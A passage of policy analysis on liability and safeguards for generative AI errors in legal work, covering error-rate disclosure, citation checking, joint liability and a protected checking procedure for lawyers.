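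Disclosing error rates would help law firms choose between tools and decide how much to check. Published studies are a poor substitute because, as *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out, they measure different tasks and appear slowly, while the tools change quickly. Vendors might respond to a disclosure duty by tuning their products to the test. An independent tester could limit this by keeping the questions secret and repeating the test after each model change. Publishing examples of a tool's worst mistakes would also make lawyers less likely to stop checking its output because it scored 98%.

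Built-in checking is probably the cheapest improvement, but software that confirms only that a case exists would miss real cases that do not support the argument, as *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) warns. Lawyers might also read too much into a green tick. The tool should therefore state exactly what it has checked, mark whether the case supports the argument as still to be judged, and show the relevant passage alongside. Small integrators may object that they can't afford a complete legal database. Free public access to case law, which Liu and colleagues recommend, would help them as well as people without lawyers.

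Nguyen and colleagues propose joint liability as the remedy. When several parties cause the same harm, anyone who carelessly deployed or used generative AI could have to pay the victim's full compensation. Nevada and Oregon already apply a similar rule to some kinds of pollution. The rule would help most when the user has no money or insurance. In the late-filing example, the law firm is probably insured, so the bank would gain little. Joint liability would also not help victims who receive the extra blame themselves, as happened in 23 of the 97 records where participants had blamed the AI system.

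The researchers accept that joint liability could burden small AI companies and slow innovation, but think the stronger incentive to prevent harm is worth it. Restricting the rule to careless companies partly answers this objection, and requiring a minimum share of fault would protect those only slightly to blame. The third phase of the experiment suggests that jurors would not often invent fault to reach that minimum.

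A protected checking procedure would instead reward lawyers for care they can prove. To check a deadline, for example, a lawyer might have to open the current rule on the regulator's website, record the paragraph relied on, and confirm any facts about the client that could change the answer. A lawyer who did all this and still made an honest mistake would be safe from fines and discipline. Lawyers might complete the steps without thinking, or keep following a procedure that no longer suited the tools. Professional bodies could reduce these risks by inspecting samples of the records and revising the steps when new kinds of error appeared.

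The protection should apply only to penalties, not to compensation. If it covered compensation, a bank that received a wrong deadline from a careful lawyer could lose $500,000 and have nobody to claim from. The limit would leave the client's claim against the firm as it is now, and individual lawyers would still have a reason to check and to record that they did.
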